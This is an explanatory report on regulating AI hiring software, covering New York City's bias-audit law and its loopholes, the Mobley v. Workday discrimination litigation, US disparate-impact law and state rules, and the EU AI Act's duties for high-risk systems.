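New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion, if it replaces or substantially assists an employer's judgment. An independent auditor must test the software for bias by race and sex every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

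Under the city's rules, software "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A firm whose recruiters look at a score alongside a résumé can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and for combinations of the two, such as black women. If the software accepts or rejects people, the ratios compare selection rates. If it gives scores, they compare the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. The law doesn't cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might be sued under other laws.

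An audit that compares the shares of men and women scoring above the median can miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, so the published audit shows a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 140 are men and 60 are women, then women are 0.43 times as likely as men to get an interview.

The rules also let an auditor combine data from many employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. This helps a firm with too few applicants for a reliable audit of its own, but the published figures are nearly useless for judging that firm. Suppose a firm supplies 500 of the 50,000 applicants in a combined audit, half of them women, and selects women half as often as men. If the other employers select men and women equally,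 the published ratio will still be above 0.99. One vendor's results can also vary a lot between positions, as the pymetrics records showed, but Local Law 144 doesn't require separate figures for each position.

A good ratio also doesn't show that the tool works. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. Software that measures English this badly could still give every group similar scores.

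### Few published audits and little enforcement

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% may not have broken the law. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer has no such tool, has decided its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a poor result has a reason to drop the tool, or to conclude that the law doesn't cover it, before publishing anything.

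New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, then examined how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that the comptroller's report, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked companies.

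The department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a comptroller's newsletter that 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144* notes that the department also relied on complaints. Applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain, so a firm that ignores the law completely may be harder to catch than one that posts a defective audit.

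DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. In 2026 the city also passed Local Law 25, which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees (New York City Council, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026). More inspections would help, but inspectors would still be collecting pooled ratios even if they enforced the current rules perfectly.

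### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants can also sue, but they must decide whom to sue. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and that all of them turned him down. Workday replied that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

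Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. In July 2024 her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* let part of an amended complaint go ahead. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but allowed the disparate impact claims on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She found it plausible that software had rejected Mobley automatically, partly because he had received rejections outside business hours and within an hour of applying.

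In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applies a lenient test, close to asking whether the allegations are plausible. Workday could ask her to reconsider the certification once both sides had gathered evidence.

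The order separates a vendor's choices from an employer's by comparing Workday with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview anyone above a cutoff, the spreadsheet's maker isn't liable, because it took no part in the decision. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. The distinction seems sensible, because without it a vendor would be liable for criteria it never chose. But if vendors were never liable, someone rejected by the same model at 100 companies might have to bring 100 lawsuits.

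An applicant belongs to the collective only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the application automatically. One disputed tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and rates the match strong, good, fair or low. Lin wrote that a "low" rating could count as being denied a recommendation, but left the two sides to work out whether a "good" rating could.

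The complaint also alleges that a Workday connector to pymetrics' assessments learned only from employers' current staff and so helped to build a workforce like the existing one. Workday told the court that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI. The gaps researchers later found at pymetrics don't settle the dispute, because they concerned race and sex, and the collective's claim is about age.

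### Proving that the software scored someone

More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. In September 2026 the applicants also asked Lin to certify nationwide classes covering alleged discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which cites the filings. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

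Workday mainly argues that, for the overwhelming majority of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Employers switch the features on and configure them, and many never did. Workday also says that the applicants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data obtained didn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

The applicants have tried to get better evidence, with limited success:

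| Evidence | Who has it | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' applicant data | Employers, in accounts that Workday hosts | Workday doesn't have to produce it |
| Results of Workday's own bias tests | Workday | Attorney-client privilege protects them |
| Which employers switched on the AI features | Workday | Workday had to give a list to an outside administrator |
| Reports on the make-up of Workday's own workforce | Workday | Workday has to produce them |

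In a May 2026 ruling on the bias tests, applicant data and workforce reports, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided that Workday didn't control its customers' data because it had no right to obtain them on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, whose firm represents employers, report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of the organisations the applicants had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday instead. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that the court decided in July that Workday didn't possess the data either. Although the data sit on Workday's servers, its contracts bar it from freely opening customers' password-protected accounts.

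The contracts have a proper purpose, since applicants wouldn't want a software company to browse their files whenever it liked. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that they may still have to produce the data under subpoena, but subpoenas to hundreds of employers are slow and expensive. The applicants' lawyers have also made their own task harder, as the court observed that they seemed to have left whole volumes of documents unread for months.

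The workforce reports are relevant because Workday uses its own AI tools when it hires, but they are a poor substitute. The standard federal form groups employees by race, sex and type of job, not by age, and the reports leave out the people Workday turned down.

One piece of evidence seems to favor Workday. According to the company's filing, the applicants' own statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a good reason not to treat a rejection as proof that the software was responsible, but it is much weaker evidence that the software is fair, because most applications fail anyway. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, taken from a Workday witness, of more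 than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If the software halved older applicants' chance of an offer from 8% to 4%, they would fail 96% of the time with employers that used it and 92% of the time with the others. Hardly any of them could notice the difference from their own experience.

The same figures weaken the inference from Mobley's rejections. If every application had an independent one-in-13 chance of success, about one person in 3,000 would fail 100 times in a row. Workday has so many users that some persistent applicants would have this happen through bad luck, and it would happen more often to those applying for jobs that suited them badly. Mobley's rejections were enough to make his claim plausible in 2024, but they can't prove it.

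Comparing scores by age at each employer that used the tools would be far more informative than either side's evidence. Lin pointed out in 2025 that a graduation year could stand in for a missing age, and Workday confirmed that it could find an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer consented. An applicant can't show that software scored her because a contract, a legal privilege and the employer's silence keep the record from her, not because Workday's models are complex.

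Workday also argues that nobody can judge its tools as a group, because two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. Lin answered a similar argument in 2025 by noting that a single policy's effects nearly always vary across a large organisation, and that statistics can still prove its overall effect. Her answer works legally, but nationwide results could be nearly equal for older and younger applicants even if the tools treated older people badly at some employers. Applicants at those employers might then do better with separate cases, if they could find out that they were affected.

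### US law on unintended discrimination

Mobley's federal case now depends on disparate impact, because Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Most lawsuits over unanticipated unfairness are likely to depend on it too, since designers can't have intended a gap they didn't predict. Without the doctrine, a company could best avoid liability by never looking at its results.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows and to give its enforcement low priority. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on it. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules applying the doctrine to organisations that receive federal money. The EEOC had earlier cited its own AI guidance when it supported Mobley against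 Workday's attempt to have his case dismissed. It later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

But an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and private applicants can still sue. In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law, HR Dive reported. Age claims are still harder to win than race or sex claims because an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

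The retreat probably harms evidence gathering most. The EEOC can demand an employer's records while it investigates a complaint, before anyone files a lawsuit. Applicants who sue on their own have to fight for the same records in court, and they need a lawyer willing to cover the expense.

Several states have added their own duties. Since October 2025, California's regulations have explicitly applied its discrimination law to automated hiring tools. Employers there must keep the tools' data for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and it prohibits discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from defending against a discrimination claim by saying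 that AI made the decision. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but legislators postponed it in 2025 before employers had to comply.

California's law may also protect people outside California. In June 2026, Judge Lin let claims under that law proceed against Workday because the company allegedly designs and operates its tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). If that reasoning survives, the law where a vendor builds its software could matter more than the law where an applicant lives.

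### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies before anyone sues. The systems it classes as high-risk include those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or decide who qualifies for public benefits. The company that provides such a system must manage its risks, check the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document the design, and make sure the system keeps logs and people can oversee it.

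These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. The Act's bans, including one on most software that infers people's emotions at work, have applied since February 2025. During the delay, older EU laws still prohibit indirect discrimination, which closely resembles disparate impact, even when it is unintended. But applicants will wait longer for the documents and logs that could help them prove it.

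The Act is also meant to ease the shortage of data on protected attributes that hampers many audits. European data protection law tightly restricts the use of information about ethnicity, health and religion. Article 10 of the AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk system use such information where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including artificial records, would not be good enough. It must also restrict access to the information, keep it from other organisations and delete it after correcting the bias. Providers should often be able to show that artificial records are inadequate, because such records severely masked real gaps when Zaccour and colleagues tested them.

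For hiring and credit, the provider normally assesses its own compliance, without an outside auditor. The Act requires much more documentation than New York does, but less independence from the assessor.

### False assurance and useful records

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none. An employer with a published ratio of 0.95 can tell applicants that an independent auditor found no serious gap, even if the auditor pooled many employers' data and never looked at age or disability. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every Local Law 144 report they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They note that even some auditors who do this work have argued that it doesn't fully evaluate a hiring tool, which an applicant who reads only the ratio can't be expected to know.

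The charge is right about what the ratios can show, but companies wouldn't necessarily test more thoroughly if nobody required an audit, nor would outsiders necessarily see the results. Workday says it tests its software for bias, but the applicants can't read the results. Beeler protected the tests because lawyers had selected the data and wanted the results for legal advice, and because Workday hadn't submitted the data to a regulator. Maatman and colleagues now advise companies that use AI in hiring to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged.

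Privilege is useful because a company that fears creating evidence against itself may not test at all. But a private test helps applicants only if the company acts on it. Even a crude test is much harder to keep secret if the law requires the company to publish it or give it to a regulator. Failing to keep required records can also count against a company. CDF Labor Law warns employers that a court or agency may infer adverse impact when the data that would show it are missing.

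New York could keep its audit requirement but also require published results for each large position, calculated at the cutoff the employer uses, along with the raw counts so that others could recalculate the ratios. Data for small positions would still need to be pooled. Requiring more disclosure might lead more employers to claim that their tools are exempt, so the city would also have to check those claims.

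Even the present law requires employers to give notice that they use automated screening. Such notices would have been valuable in Workday's case, because they would have given applicants evidence from the employer itself that it used automated screening, which Workday says thousands of people can't establish. The students found such notices at 13 of 391 employers.
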